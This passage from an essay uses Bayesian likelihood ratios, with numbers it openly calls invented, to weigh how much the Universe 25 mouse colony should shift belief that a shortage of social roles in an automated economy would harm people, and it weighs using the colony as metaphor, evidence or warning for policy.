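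The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the collapse if $H$ is true divided by its probability if $H$ is false. If it is 1.2, then

$$\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(\text{not }H\mid E)}=\frac{0.20}{0.80}\times 1.2=0.30$$

Odds of 0.30 to 1 correspond to a probability of $0.30/1.30$, or about 23 percent, so the evidence from the mice has raised her belief by about three percentage points.

A ratio of 1.2 may seem low for such a dramatic result, but it can easily come about when mice and people may not react alike. Suppose she thinks there is a 15 percent chance that they react to a shortage of roles in the same way. In that case, the collapse had a 90 percent chance of happening if $H$ is true and a 30 percent chance if it is false. If the two species react differently, $H$ has no bearing on the mice, and the chance of a collapse is 50 percent either way. The ratio is then

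$$\frac{0.15\times 0.9+0.85\times 0.5}{0.15\times 0.3+0.85\times 0.5}=\frac{0.56}{0.47}\approx 1.2$$

She could justify a larger ratio with either of two kinds of evidence. Better animal evidence might reduce the 30 percent to 10, for example if several colonies collapsed when all their roles were full but not when they were equally crowded and had roles to spare. Evidence that people react as mice do might raise the 15 percent to 60, for example if children whose parents had lost their roles had unusual trouble forming friendships and, later, families.

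| | 15 percent chance that mice and people react alike | 60 percent chance that they do |
|---|---|---|
| Universe 25 alone | Ratio 1.2, belief rises to 23 percent | Ratio 1.9, belief rises to 33 percent |
| Several colonies that isolate the shortage of roles | Ratio 1.3, belief rises to 24 percent | Ratio 2.8, belief rises to 42 percent |

All these numbers are invented, but they show that better mouse experiments would hardly help while the link to people remains doubtful. Findings about people would help more. They would also be evidence for $H$ themselves, so she should raise the initial 20 percent before she considers the mice. By the time Universe 25 could make much difference to her estimate, most of her evidence for $H$ would already come from findings about people.

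The mouse experiments could still be useful where we lack human evidence, such as on children who grow up among adults with secure incomes and no jobs. Calhoun's account suggests watching how parents in that situation treat their children. The nearest human case is mildly encouraging, since most families in Marienthal kept looking after their children.

### Metaphors and warnings

Some people who tell the story of Universe 25 may say they only mean it as a metaphor. Metaphors can be useful without being evidence. Diamandis and Kotler give the example of neuroscientists who compared the brain to a computer and began to describe thinking in terms of inputs, outputs and memory. That comparison was useful because researchers could build models from it and test them against real brains.

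A writer who uses the mice as a metaphor can't also count them as support. Danaylov counts them as support when he cites the colony as evidence that abundance without purpose is a crisis. One way to tell the two uses apart is to remove the mice from the argument and see whether the case for worrying about automation gets weaker. The mice were only an illustration if it doesn't, but if it does, the writer was using them as evidence and readers should judge them that way.

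Calling the story a warning is a better defence, because people can reasonably act on warnings that are probably false. Most smoke alarms go off because of burnt toast, but it still makes sense to check the kitchen. A government might likewise prepare for a danger that is only 20 percent likely to be real.

But it could have decided to do that without the evidence from the mice. Suppose a program would prevent $100 billion of harm if $H$ is true and do nothing if $H$ is false. If Universe 25 raises the probability of $H$ from 20 to 23 percent, the program's expected benefit rises from $20 billion to $23 billion. The experiment should therefore change the decision only if the program costs between those two amounts.

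A useful warning also has to suggest what to do. In *Principles for a New Utopianism*, Cave (2026) argues that averting an apocalypse is not enough and that people must decide what changes they want AGI to bring. Universe 25 is little help in making that decision, because each explanation of the collapse suggests a different policy. A government that blamed comfort might cut benefits to make people struggle, while one that blamed a shortage of roles might fund apprenticeships and community clubs. If the shortage of roles was the real problem, cutting benefits would leave young people who can't find a first job with neither money nor a role, much like the people of Marienthal.
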